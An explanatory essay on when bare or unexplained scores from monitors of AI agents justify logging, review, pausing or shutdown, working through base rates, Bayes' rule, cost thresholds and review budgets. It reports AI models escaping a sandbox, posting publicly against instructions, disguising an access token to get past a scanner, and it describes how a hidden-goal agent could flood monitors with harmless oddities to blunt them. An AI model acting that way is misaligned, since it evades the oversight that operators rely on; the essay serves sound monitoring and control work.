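# Should unexplained flags from AI monitors trigger intervention?

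## What an unexplained flag is, and what can follow from one

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools. It runs a command, reads the result, picks the next command and so on, sometimes for hours. No company has enough people to read all of this, so companies that run agents use monitors, which are automated systems that score or classify the agents' actions by how suspicious they look. Most scores are low and nobody looks at them. When a score is high, someone has to decide what to do, and they may have nothing to go on but the number.

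Suppose an agent has spent three hours repairing the test suite of a payments service when its monitor's score jumps to 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1 where anything above 0.80 raises an alarm. The engineer on duty reads the log and finds test runs, error messages, small edits and one look at a configuration file outside the project folder. That file may have raised the score, or an oddly worded comment may have, or something no person would recognise. The engineer can let the agent carry on, ask a colleague to look more closely, block the agent's access to that file, or shut the session down and lose three hours of work. Whether any of these is justified depends first on what a score of 0.91 means.

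### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw and did in one task or session. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that may secretly pursue a goal of their own, treats it as an ordered list of the agent's tool actions, each paired with the tool's output. The monitor takes the user's task and a view of this list, which may omit parts, and returns a score $s$ for how suspicious the trajectory is. A flag is the signal that this score is above a certain value, called the threshold.

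Somebody has to choose the threshold. *Back to Basics* works backwards from the reviewers' time, by way of the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The operator picks a tolerable rate $\alpha$, runs the monitor on trajectories known to be benign, and puts the threshold $q_\alpha$ where only a fraction $\alpha$ of them score higher. With $\alpha$ at 1%, one benign trajectory in a hundred goes to a person. The best monitor is then the one that catches the most harm within that limit:

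$$\text{maximise } P(s > q_\alpha \text{ if harmful}) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad P(s > q_\alpha \text{ if harmless}) \text{ at or below } \alpha.$$

Here, "harmful" means that the agent pursued a malicious side task. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, which equals one minus the first probability. The formula has no term for reasons, so a monitor could be optimal by this standard without ever explaining anything.

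The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, whether or not a monitor flags them. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the traffic as well as on the monitor, and if harmful cases are rare enough, it can be poor even when the false-positive rate is low.

In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran Jev, a small, cheap classifier, over 220,297 recorded tool calls from real work. With the threshold at 0.5, Jev flagged 3,814 of them, or 1.73%. Of 18 hazards that Olickel had reviewed, ten scored at or above the threshold and eight fell below it, a miss rate of 44%, though 18 cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. To measure precision, somebody would have to read the flagged calls and count the ones that deserved a flag. About 1% of decisions also reversed when Olickel retried them. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 2,200 calls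 would reverse, which is a large number relative to 3,814 flags, and some flags would disappear on a second run even though the agent's conduct hadn't changed.

### How a flag comes to lack a reason

A flag is unexplained when it comes without a reason that a reviewer could check against the record. A reason here means a specific statement of what is wrong and where. A flag can be unexplained because of how the monitor works, because of what its operator asked it to produce, or because the text it produced does not reliably explain its score.

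The oldest kind of monitor that raises unexplained flags is the statistical outlier detector. It builds a profile of normal activity from past records and scores each new case by its distance from that profile. Some detectors can also report which feature deviates most, such as an agent reading 340 files when a dozen is typical. Whether 340 is too many depends on the task, and the detector may have no information about the task.

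A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token of text it processes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a method in which engineers collect activations from one middle layer of the deployed model, using sequences whose correct classification they already know, and train a logistic regression or a small neural network to reproduce those labels. When the probe is in use, a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure. The paper's probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But a probe computes its score from thousands of numbers, few of which have a known meaning, so it gives a reviewer no written explanation for a flag.

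A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs, and it could write down its reasons for a flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes such monitors as potentially precise, but slow and costly if called often, while probes used alone tend to be less accurate. Operators therefore often pair the two. They also reduce the text monitor's cost by shortening its answer. Daly, in *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, introduces Jev as "a model that doesn't write the explanation", and the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is a language model limited to a single yes or no. In these cases the reason is missing by design, and the operator could reverse that choice by paying for more text.

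A bare number from a language model can mean several things. The scoring instructions in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) define 100 as certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable and 50 as having no idea, so a 50 there does not mean moderate guilt. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) write out their reasoning and then give a score from 1 to 10, which worked significantly better than a yes or no when false positives had to be rare. If the monitor refuses to answer or garbles the format, the software enters a 5, so a reviewer who sees only that score cannot tell a refusal from mild suspicion.

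A monitor may also give a reason that did not drive its score. A model can fluently explain its verdict without any access to what led to it. The evidence for this worry is indirect, because it concerns language models' reports about themselves in general, not monitors' rationales. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. The results were "fairly messy", and other factors could account for much of what looked like self-knowledge. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has also said that a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

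Whether an explanation reflects how the monitor reached its score matters more for some uses than for others. If a monitor gives a score of 0.91 and writes "the agent read a password file at action 212", an engineer can check whether that is true by looking at action 212, regardless of what produced the score. If the statement is false, the engineer still has an unexplained score, which may be right.

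### Four things people call a reason

"Give us the reason for the flag" is an ambiguous request. The engineer in the payments case might get any of these in reply:

- a pointer to the suspect step: "action 212";
- a category code: "credential access";
- an account of what moved the score: "with the configuration file's path removed from the input, the score falls to 0.35";
- a justification for acting: "the user asked for working tests, the tests do not need this file, the file holds the password to the live database, and nobody gave the agent permission to read it".

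A monitor may be able to supply only one of these. A probe that scores every token can give a rough pointer without a category or justification. This takes no extra work, because the operator can see where in the text the score rose. The labels in Olickel's review of hazards, such as "scope escape" and "unowned delete", are category codes. Neither a pointer nor a code alone is a reason in the sense defined above, but together they make a minimal one. For example, "credential access at action 212" identifies what is wrong and where, and an operator can check it in a minute.

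The account of what moved the score is about the monitor. An engineer needs it to debug a monitor that keeps raising false alarms, and it may show that the score depended on the word "payments", but it does not settle whether the agent did anything wrong. The justification is about the agent, the task and the user's permission, and a careful reviewer could write it from the log without running the monitor. A demand that monitors "explain themselves" could therefore be a demand for the account or for the justification, and meeting one does little to meet the other.

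### Unusual and wrong

An anomaly is something unusual, which isn't necessarily misconduct, but writing on monitors often blurs the two. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, for example, defines its subject as automated systems that track agents' behaviour, "flag anomalies", and then halt the agent or escalate to a person, although these systems are meant to catch failures to meet users' goals.

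*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a run in which the unusual acts and the wrong acts were mostly different ones. OpenAI had an internal model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat tool. The model invented a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, which was unusual but welcome, since it was a significant improvement. It then posted the result as a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public GitHub site, as the contest's own instructions ask. Coding agents open pull requests routinely, but this one broke an explicit instruction. The model had also spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to block external access, which was both unusual and wrong. A detector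 tuned to rarity might have caught the sandbox escape, but it might equally have flagged the learning-rate schedule.

A series of actions can also amount to misconduct when each step looks acceptable. In another OpenAI case, a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an access token, so the model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI responded to incidents like these by having its monitor read the whole trajectory as it develops, rather than only the latest action. This helps the monitor catch more misconduct, but it makes an unexplained flag harder to use, because the problem may lie in how actions an hour apart combine.

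A monitor's error rates also depend on what its designers counted as wrong. *Back to Basics* counts a trajectory as harmful if the agent pursued a malicious side task. The speedrun agent arguably had no such side task, since it was publishing the results of the task it had been set. Its trajectory would therefore be labelled harmless and a flag on it would count as a false positive, though OpenAI did not see it that way.

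### From a log entry to a finding of fault

An intervention is anything done because of a flag. The mildest is logging, in which the system stores the score and nobody acts unless a later event gives them a reason to look. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that can run probes this way alongside the model without slowing its responses. A stronger intervention is to rank flagged cases for review, highest score first, so that people use their review budget (the number of cases they can examine in a given period) on the cases most likely to be real problems. Neither intervention interrupts the agent's work.

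A second check examines the flagged case with a test that uses more resources. In a two-stage check, a first test that uses few resources selects the only cases the second will examine. In the Gemini system, extreme probe scores settle a case without further testing, while a language model examines the uncertain middle, about 8% of cases. This combination has a lower error rate than either the probes or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists more layers: activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Later checks in such a system may supply a reason for a flag that was initially unexplained.

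Blocking is the first intervention the agent encounters. The monitor refuses one action and the agent continues by another route, as in Claude Code's auto mode, so a false alarm only forces a detour. The next intervention is a pause for human review. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session and alert the user, who examines it and may resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a stricter rule for the company's research systems. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

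Stopping the session ends the work and loses whatever the agent had not saved. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Reaching that decision can take longer, because OpenAI's August rules allow up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out and another 30 for staff to clear it. A session can also be stopped without any suspicion. Control Room halts model output if Control Room itself goes down, and an operator can set Khatri's probes to "fail closed", which ends the request if the probe does not return a result in time.

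The last intervention is to attribute fault, which means concluding that an agent, or the people who built or deployed it, did wrong. This requires more than the other interventions do, because someone must establish what happened and usually why. When shell commands hung, one of OpenAI's long-running models issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. A monitor can rightly block such a command before anyone decides whether it was clumsiness or sabotage, but a finding of fault requires that decision. Reaching one can take an enormous amount of work. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe how the evaluation group METR investigated a hack by a swarm of agents, known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly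 $400,000 on AI credits to analyse them and still had doubts about whether its AI assistants had reported the evidence truthfully.

The responses, from a log entry to a finding of fault, are roughly in order of how much harm they do when a flag is mistaken, though the order can differ in particular cases. For example, pausing an agent halfway through moving a live database may do more damage than ending a session that had only been reading files.

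### Three positions

People who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about what an operator may do about a score of 0.91 that comes with no explanation. On one view, the operator may act on the score alone, and even stop the agent, if past flags at this level have been right often enough given the harm at stake. Supporters of this view think a written reason would add reassurance but delay the response. *Back to Basics* bases its objective on a similar view, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule also tends toward it. The view depends on the validation results from the test cases also holding for the agent now running, which may be a newer model on an unfamiliar task.

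The opposite view is that nobody should interrupt an agent without giving a reason. Scores alone can justify logging, ranking and second checks, but a block, a pause or a stop requires a stated reason that somebody can check and dispute. Otherwise the user cannot correct a mistake, and the operator learns little from it. Under this rule, a probe could never halt anything by itself, however good its record. The view also assumes that reasons help people tell true flags from false ones. The requirement makes things worse if fluent but mistaken reasons mostly persuade reviewers to agree with the monitor.

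The remaining position is that more severe interventions should require fuller reasons. A score might suffice for a second look, and a pointer with a category code for blocking one action, while a finding of fault would need a full justification. Partnership on AI comes close to this position by tying the strength of monitoring to the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and what the agent's design enables it to do. But its scale measures the danger of the action, not the severity of the response, and the two scales can conflict in an emergency. An agent that is copying out a company's passwords calls for the most drastic intervention when there is least time to find a reason for it.

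## Theory: when a bare score justifies acting

An operator can quantify the case for acting on a score alone. Suppose its agents complete 1,000,000 trajectories, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. These invented figures describe a fairly good monitor and agents that rarely do harm.

### From error rates to precision

The monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful trajectories and 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of 0.89%. The odds are therefore 111 to 1 against a flagged agent having done something wrong, though someone who knew only the two error rates might well assume that it probably had.

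Bayes' rule, the theorem for reversing a conditional probability, gives the general formula. Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. A share $bd$ of all trajectories is both harmful and flagged, and a share $(1-b)\alpha$ is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)\alpha}.$$

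The rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{d}{\alpha}.$$

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by $d/\alpha$, which is 90 here. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they reach only about 1 to 111.

Catching more of the harmful cases barely raises precision. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor that flagged all 100 of them would have a precision of 0.99%. Cutting that rate to 0.01% while still catching 90 would leave about 100 false flags and raise precision to about 47%.

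### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this reasoning to software that monitors computers for break-ins. He expanded the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. In his example, a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

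He then imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive, a base rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, the site's security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits a detector. In published test results, several systems missed his target of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of between ten and a thousand.

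The arithmetic is sound, but Axelsson's pessimism also depends on his belief that a security officer who kept meeting false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. He also called his probabilities subjective. And he assumed that every alarm goes to a person who must decide whether to believe it, but an operator can act on an alarm without believing it if the response takes little effort and does little harm.

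### Weighing the two mistakes

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged case is harmful. Acting averts a loss $L$ if the case is harmful and costs $c$ if it is harmless. On average, acting beats doing nothing when $pL > (1-p)c$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

Suppose a harmful trajectory does $10,000 of damage unless somebody intervenes. Pausing a harmless agent wastes $5, so a pause is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.05%. Shutting down a harmless agent wastes $1,000 of work, which raises the threshold to 9.1%. The flag in the example implies a 0.89% probability of harm, which justifies a pause but not a shutdown. Pausing all 10,089 flagged agents would avert $900,000 of damage and waste about $50,000. Shutting them all down would avert the same damage but waste almost $10 million.

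Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended a method they had published in 2001 and set the choice out as a decision tree. They write the two costs as a ratio, $r = L/c$, and assume that correct responses cost nothing. In units of one false response, the expected cost per session is

$$\min\{\,r(1-d)b,\ (1-\alpha)(1-b)\,\} + \min\{\,r\,d\,b,\ \alpha(1-b)\,\}.$$

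The first term covers sessions without an alarm and the second covers sessions with one. In each case, the operator ignores or responds, whichever has the lower cost, so the best policy can be to do the opposite of what the detector indicates. For a detector modelled on one from a 1998 test sponsored by the US military, and a cost ratio of 500, they found that an operator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million are intrusions. If more than 0.71% are intrusions, the operator should treat every session as an intrusion, even without an alarm.

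In the 1998 test, 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusions. At that base rate, the detector's best setting catches 72% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 0.015% of sessions. By Bayes' rule, about 24% of its alarms would be real. The operator should still respond to each one, although Axelsson thought operators would lose faith in a detector whose alarms were wrong half the time. Ulvila and Gaffney rejected any fixed target for false alarms, including Axelsson's, because the right setting also depends on the costs and the base rate.

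Responding to every detected attack can be worse than responding selectively. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002) scored types of attack by the damage they do and the effort of responding. An attacker who gains full control of a machine from outside does 100 points of damage and takes 60 to deal with, so the system responds. A simple scan of the network does 2 points of damage and takes 5 to deal with, so the system only logs it. On a test set where ignoring every attack gave a total of 38,256 points, one of their detectors reduced the total to 27,105 by responding to everything it detected, and to 24,646 by responding only when the damage exceeded the effort of responding.

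But their rule compares the two costs as if the alarm were certainly right. This did little harm in their test, where the detectors misclassified fewer than 0.2% of connections. In the million-trajectory example, however, a shutdown costs $1,000 and the damage is $10,000, so an operator following the rule would shut down every flagged agent and lose about $9.1 million overall.

The threshold $c/(c+L)$ is limited because it compares acting only with doing nothing. If a $5 pause would avert all of the damage, a shutdown is not worth its cost at any probability of harm. If the pause would avert only half, the shutdown costs $995 more and averts the other $5,000 of damage, so it is better than the pause only when the probability of harm is above 16.6%. An operator with several possible interventions has to compare each with the next milder one.

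Researchers can sometimes measure these thresholds directly. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculated what share of a monitor's flags must be correct for interrupting a model's reasoning, with a warning that a step may be wrong, to improve results overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the share was 56% to 59%, because the warning often derailed sound reasoning. Another model recovered so well from needless warnings that interrupting it helped overall even when more than 70% of the flags were false. The same flag could therefore justify interrupting one model but not another.

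### A reason as a second test

In this framework, a reason for a flag is further evidence about whether the flag is true. Suppose the monitor, or an engineer reading the log, looks for a checkable reason behind each flag and finds one for 80% of true flags and 5% of false ones. Finding a reason then multiplies the odds of harm by 80/5, or 16, while finding none multiplies them by 20/95, or about 0.21.

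| What the operator has | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Probability of harm | $5 pause | $1,000 shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, before any search for a reason | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Flag with a checkable reason | 72 | 500 | 12.6% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Flag for which no reason turned up | 18 | 9,499 | 0.19% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The last two columns compare each intervention with doing nothing. The shutdown is justified only when the flag comes with a reason, which raises the chance that the flag is right to 12.6%, above the 9.1% threshold. The pause is justified either way, since even a flag that stays unexplained after a search is almost four times as likely to be right as the pause requires. An operator that refused to pause any agent without a reason would save about $47,500 in needless pauses but let through 18 harmful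 trajectories, which would do $180,000 of damage. Requiring a reason before interrupting an agent is therefore roughly right for the shutdown but loses money for cheap interventions such as the pause.

When an engineer looks hard and finds nothing, the probability of harm falls by almost four-fifths. The engineer should then be much less worried than before the search, but still more worried than about an agent that was never flagged, because only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged trajectories (about 0.001%) are harmful.

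Ulvila and Gaffney's analysis of two detectors supports treating a reason as a second test. Adding a second independent detector of equal quality cut the expected cost at the 1998 base rate from 0.009 to under 0.003 per session. Adding a clearly worse detector to a good one also helped, as long as its errors were independent. The best way to combine detectors depended on the base rate. At 6.5 intrusions per 100,000 sessions, it was best to respond when either detector raised an alarm. When intrusions were rarer than about 1 in 400,000 sessions, it was best to respond only when both did. Requiring a reason as well as a score is a "both" policy, which suits rare harms and burdensome responses but in other cases misses harms that the score alone would have caught.

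### Inputs that nobody knows well

All of this assumes the operator knows the base rate, but operators of AI agents usually don't. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in the text they read. They expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of real sessions. In eleven earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. Precision measured on such a test set is almost no guide to precision in use. For this reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid measures that depend on the share of harmful cases and report how many harmful cases a monitor catches within a fixed false-positive rate.

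Some decisions don't require a precise base rate. In the example, the pause is worthwhile if at least 6 trajectories per million are harmful, while the shutdown requires about 1,100 per million. An operator who believes only that the rate is between 10 and 1,000 per million can therefore conclude that the pause is justified and the shutdown is not.

The error rates may shift as well. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* reports that, at an attack rate of 2%, one detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to look suspicious. So "1% of harmless cases" means little unless the kind of harmless case is specified. Human auditors' error rates may shift too. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) calculates that if 1% of assignments involved sabotage, only 1.6% of its human auditors'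 flags would be correct. It adds that this calculation holds their error rates fixed, and that people who expect sabotage to be rare may judge differently.

The loss $L$ is even harder to estimate. Lee and colleagues warn that attempts to quantify every cost usually mislead, and recommend ranking costs by rough size instead. This works when the possible losses are of similar size, but a few things an agent might do, such as leaking a company's signing keys, are far worse than the rest. If $L$ were above about $111,000, the bare flag would justify the shutdown too. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing research activity makes sense if a breach of a critical boundary would cost vastly more than a pause. But if $L$ were $10 million, the shutdown threshold would fall to 0.01%, which is the base rate, so even shutting down agents at random would roughly break even. An operator who is free to choose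 $L$ can therefore justify any intervention, so the estimate of $L$ needs as much scrutiny as the monitor's record.

### A score of 0.91 is not a probability

The rule requires the probability of harm, which a monitor's score rarely is. A score is calibrated if, among all cases scored 0.91, 91% turn out to be harmful. Even a calibrated score stays calibrated only while the base rate stays the same. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on a test set in which half the cases are harmful. Because the odds of harm start out even, a score of 0.91 corresponds to evidence of about 10 to 1. If only one in 10,000 agents is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.1%. That is far below 91%, though it would still be enough to justify the $5 pause.

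An operator can sidestep the meaning of the score by using only the threshold and measuring how often flags are right. But the threshold may not behave in use as it did in testing. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on agents facing planted instructions and got 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao also gives the number $m$ of independent harmless cases an operator needs before it can set a threshold with confidence $1-\delta$ that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$:

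$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The low false-positive rates that would make bare scores persuasive are the hardest to demonstrate. Demonstrating a rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 cases. Demonstrating the 0.01% rate that raised precision to 47% in the example takes about 30,000, and somebody has to be sure that all of them are harmless.

The example counts trajectories, but many monitors score every action, so a long session gives a harmless agent many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each action has an independent 5% chance of doing so, Gao calculates that 40% of harmless ten-action tasks will raise at least one flag. Real flags tend to cluster, which makes the share of flagged sessions somewhat lower. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe on agents that another agent kept pressing to reveal a secret. With the threshold set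 to flag 5% of ordinary steps, 59% of the sessions in which the agent never gave in still raised a flag, compared with the 69% that independence would predict. Raghav therefore recommends a lenient threshold for sending a step to a second check and a much stricter one, set per session, for halting the agent.

### Errors that go together

The result for flags with reasons depends a good deal on the assumption that only 5% of false flags come with one. If more than 7.2% did, a flag with a reason would fall short of the shutdown threshold. If a language model supplied the reasons and could produce a plausible one for 40% of false flags, finding a reason would only double the odds of harm, raising the probability to 1.8%.

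A figure that high is possible when the score and the reason come from the same model, or from two similar ones, since whatever misled the first may mislead the second. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. The two best models from one company will therefore be less independent than an operator may expect. Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine leading models was worth about two independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging removes individual judges' mistakes but not the ones they all share.

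An operator also cannot detect the problem by checking whether its monitors agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction. Somebody has to establish the truth of some flagged cases by other means.

Raghav tested a second opinion by halting an agent only when both the probe and a text monitor reading the same input flagged the same step. The thresholds were set so that at most one harmless session in twenty was halted. The best such pair caught 9 of 38 leaks, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav concludes that the second check should come from a source with different information, such as a person, a stronger model or a test of the agent's drafted reply before it is sent. A reason given with a flag meets this requirement if a reviewer checks it against the log, because the log supplies evidence that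 the score did not. The reason may add almost nothing if the reviewer only reads it and finds it convincing.

### Costs that a per-case sum leaves out

The estimate of about $50,000 for 9,999 false pauses assumes that the last pause costs the same $5 as the first. But people adapt to false alarms, which is where Axelsson's guess about the security officer enters the formula. Suppose a pause works by asking the user to look at the session, and users who have seen hundreds of needless pauses click "resume" on 95% of the harmful ones too. Pausing a harmful session then averts only $500 on average, the threshold rises from 0.05% to almost 1%, and a flag at 0.89% no longer justifies even a pause. The monitor is as accurate as before, but its earlier false alarms have used up the limited attention that made the pause work.

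False stops also tend to fall on the same people. A team that maintains a payments service handles passwords and customer records all day, so its legitimate work looks like theft to many monitors. If that team gets a tenth of the false pauses, or about 1,000, it may well switch the monitor off or move its agents somewhere unmonitored. The operator then loses protection in every later case too, and calculations for individual cases don't include that loss. Even a single false stop can be serious. Lee and colleagues note that cutting off a legitimate user can do as much harm as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable.

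An adversary can exploit false alarms. Axelsson repeats old security lore that a burglar should tamper with an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off by mistake. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who flood a response team with reports until it raises its thresholds and ignores a real attack. An AI agent with a hidden goal might do something similar by taking many odd but harmless actions before the one that matters. The calculation for a single flag treats the base rate and error rates as fixed, but such an agent would choose its actions to change them.

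## Theory: how to spend a limited review budget

In the example of a million trajectories, the monitor raises 10,089 flags. If a careful review of each flag takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes about 2,500 hours, which is more than one engineer works in a year. An operator with less time than that needs a rule for choosing which flags people review.

### Capacity sets the threshold

Suppose a team can review 2,000 out of a million trajectories. The obvious rule is to rank them all by score and review the top 2,000. The score of the 2,000th trajectory is then the threshold, and because nearly all the trajectories above it are harmless, the false-positive rate is just under 0.2%. If a third of the reviewers leave, the threshold rises even if the agents' behavior stays the same. A flag under this rule therefore means only that a trajectory ranked high enough for the team to have time to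 review it.

Pramod and colleagues apply the same principle when they compare monitors at a fixed false-positive rate, which they cap at 10%. The term "audit budget" for such a limit comes from AI control research, which studies how to use AI agents safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The F1 score, a common alternative, shares precision's dependence on the base rate, which benchmarks set artificially high. It combines precision $P$ with the share of harmful cases caught, $d$:

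$$F_1 = \frac{2Pd}{P + d}.$$

The monitor in the example would have an F1 of 0.94 out of a possible 1 on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, but its F1 on the million trajectories is 0.018. The catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't fall with the base rate in this way, but it can still make a monitor look better than it would be in practice. Flagging 10% of a million trajectories would mean 100,000 reviews. A team with time for 2,000 has to set a much higher threshold and will usually catch less.

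Some monitors exceed the review budget at any threshold that flags anything. The monitors in this benchmark give scores from 1 to 10, so many trajectories can tie for the top score. If a fraction $\phi$ of harmless trajectories get the top score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least that fraction of them. In a test with malicious instructions planted in the agent's tool results, one monitor could not get its false-positive rate below 63%, and another could not get below 86%. The agent had refused the planted instruction in every harmless session, but these monitors rated the instruction rather than the agent's response to it. When told to rate only the agent's actions, the first monitor caught 99.7% of the harmful sessions within the budget.

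If 5,000 trajectories tie for the top score and an operator has time to review only 2,000, the score can't help the operator choose which ones to review. Even a category code with no further explanation would help rank them.

Timing also affects how useful a review is. The benchmark includes attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The monitor with the 63% floor caught 96% of these harmful sessions within the budget. But even at its best threshold for timing, its first flag fell between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 17% of them. In most of the others, it flagged too early. A reviewer who opens a session that early may find nothing wrong and clear it.

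### What happens to flags without a reason

The search for reasons in the last section split the million trajectories into three pools. The table assumes that a reviewer always recognises harm and that finding a harmful case in time prevents $10,000 of damage.

| Pool | Trajectories | Harmful | Reviews per harmful case | Damage averted per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag with a checkable reason | 572 | 72 | 8 | $1,259 |
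| Flag without one | 9,517 | 18 | 529 | $19 |
| No flag | 989,911 | 10 | 98,991 | $0.10 |

Reviewing only the flags with a reason cuts the number of reviews from 10,089 to 572, but misses 18 of the 90 harmful cases that the monitor caught. For a team with time for 600 reviews, this is close to the best use of that time, even if having a reason doesn't make each review faster. A team with time for 2,000 should continue past the first 572, since the other 1,428 reviews would find two or three more harmful cases. It is therefore better to use reasons to decide which flags to review first than to exclude flags without one.

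The operator might check the discarded flags by sampling 500 of them. On average this finds about one of the 18, and 38% of the time it finds none, so a clean sample doesn't show that the discarded flags were harmless. Whether the operator should read more of them depends on how much damage a missed case would do. If the damage is $10,000, each review averts about $19 on average, which is roughly the cost of a quarter of an hour of an engineer's time, so the decision is marginal. At $1 million the decision is easy, because each review averts about $1,900.

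The table also does not distinguish between kinds of harmful cases. The 18 flagged without a reason are probably the hardest to put into words, such as harm that results from the combination of two actions an hour apart. An operator that always discards unexplained flags would then miss the same kind of misconduct every month, and nothing in its records would show that this kind existed.

### Why some reviews should be random

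Random review of unflagged trajectories can reveal that a monitor is missing many more harmful ones than the team assumed. The last row of the table shows little benefit from random review because the monitor missed only ten harmful trajectories, so a random 1,000 of the unflagged ones would have a 1% chance of containing even one of them. If the monitor had missed 10,000, the random 1,000 would contain about ten. A team that read every flag and nothing else would still find 90 true flags and roughly 10,000 false ones, so it couldn't detect the increase.

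Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the truth about it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to 2017 and an older medical version, verification bias, to 1983. A hospital that gives the definitive test only to selected patients will misjudge how accurate its first test is. An operator that retrains a monitor on reviewed flags has the same problem, and the new monitor is also trained only on cases the old one flagged.

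Reading a few unflagged cases on a hunch does not solve the problem. The NBA, the US basketball league, publishes reviews of its referees' decisions in the last two minutes of close games. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) points out that these reviews cover every foul the referees called but only some of the moments when they called nothing, which the reviewers choose by an unrecorded judgment of what mattered. The classical corrections assume that the choice of which cases to review depends only on the test result and recorded facts. The NBA's reviews break that assumption, and so does an engineer who opens a session because it "looked odd".

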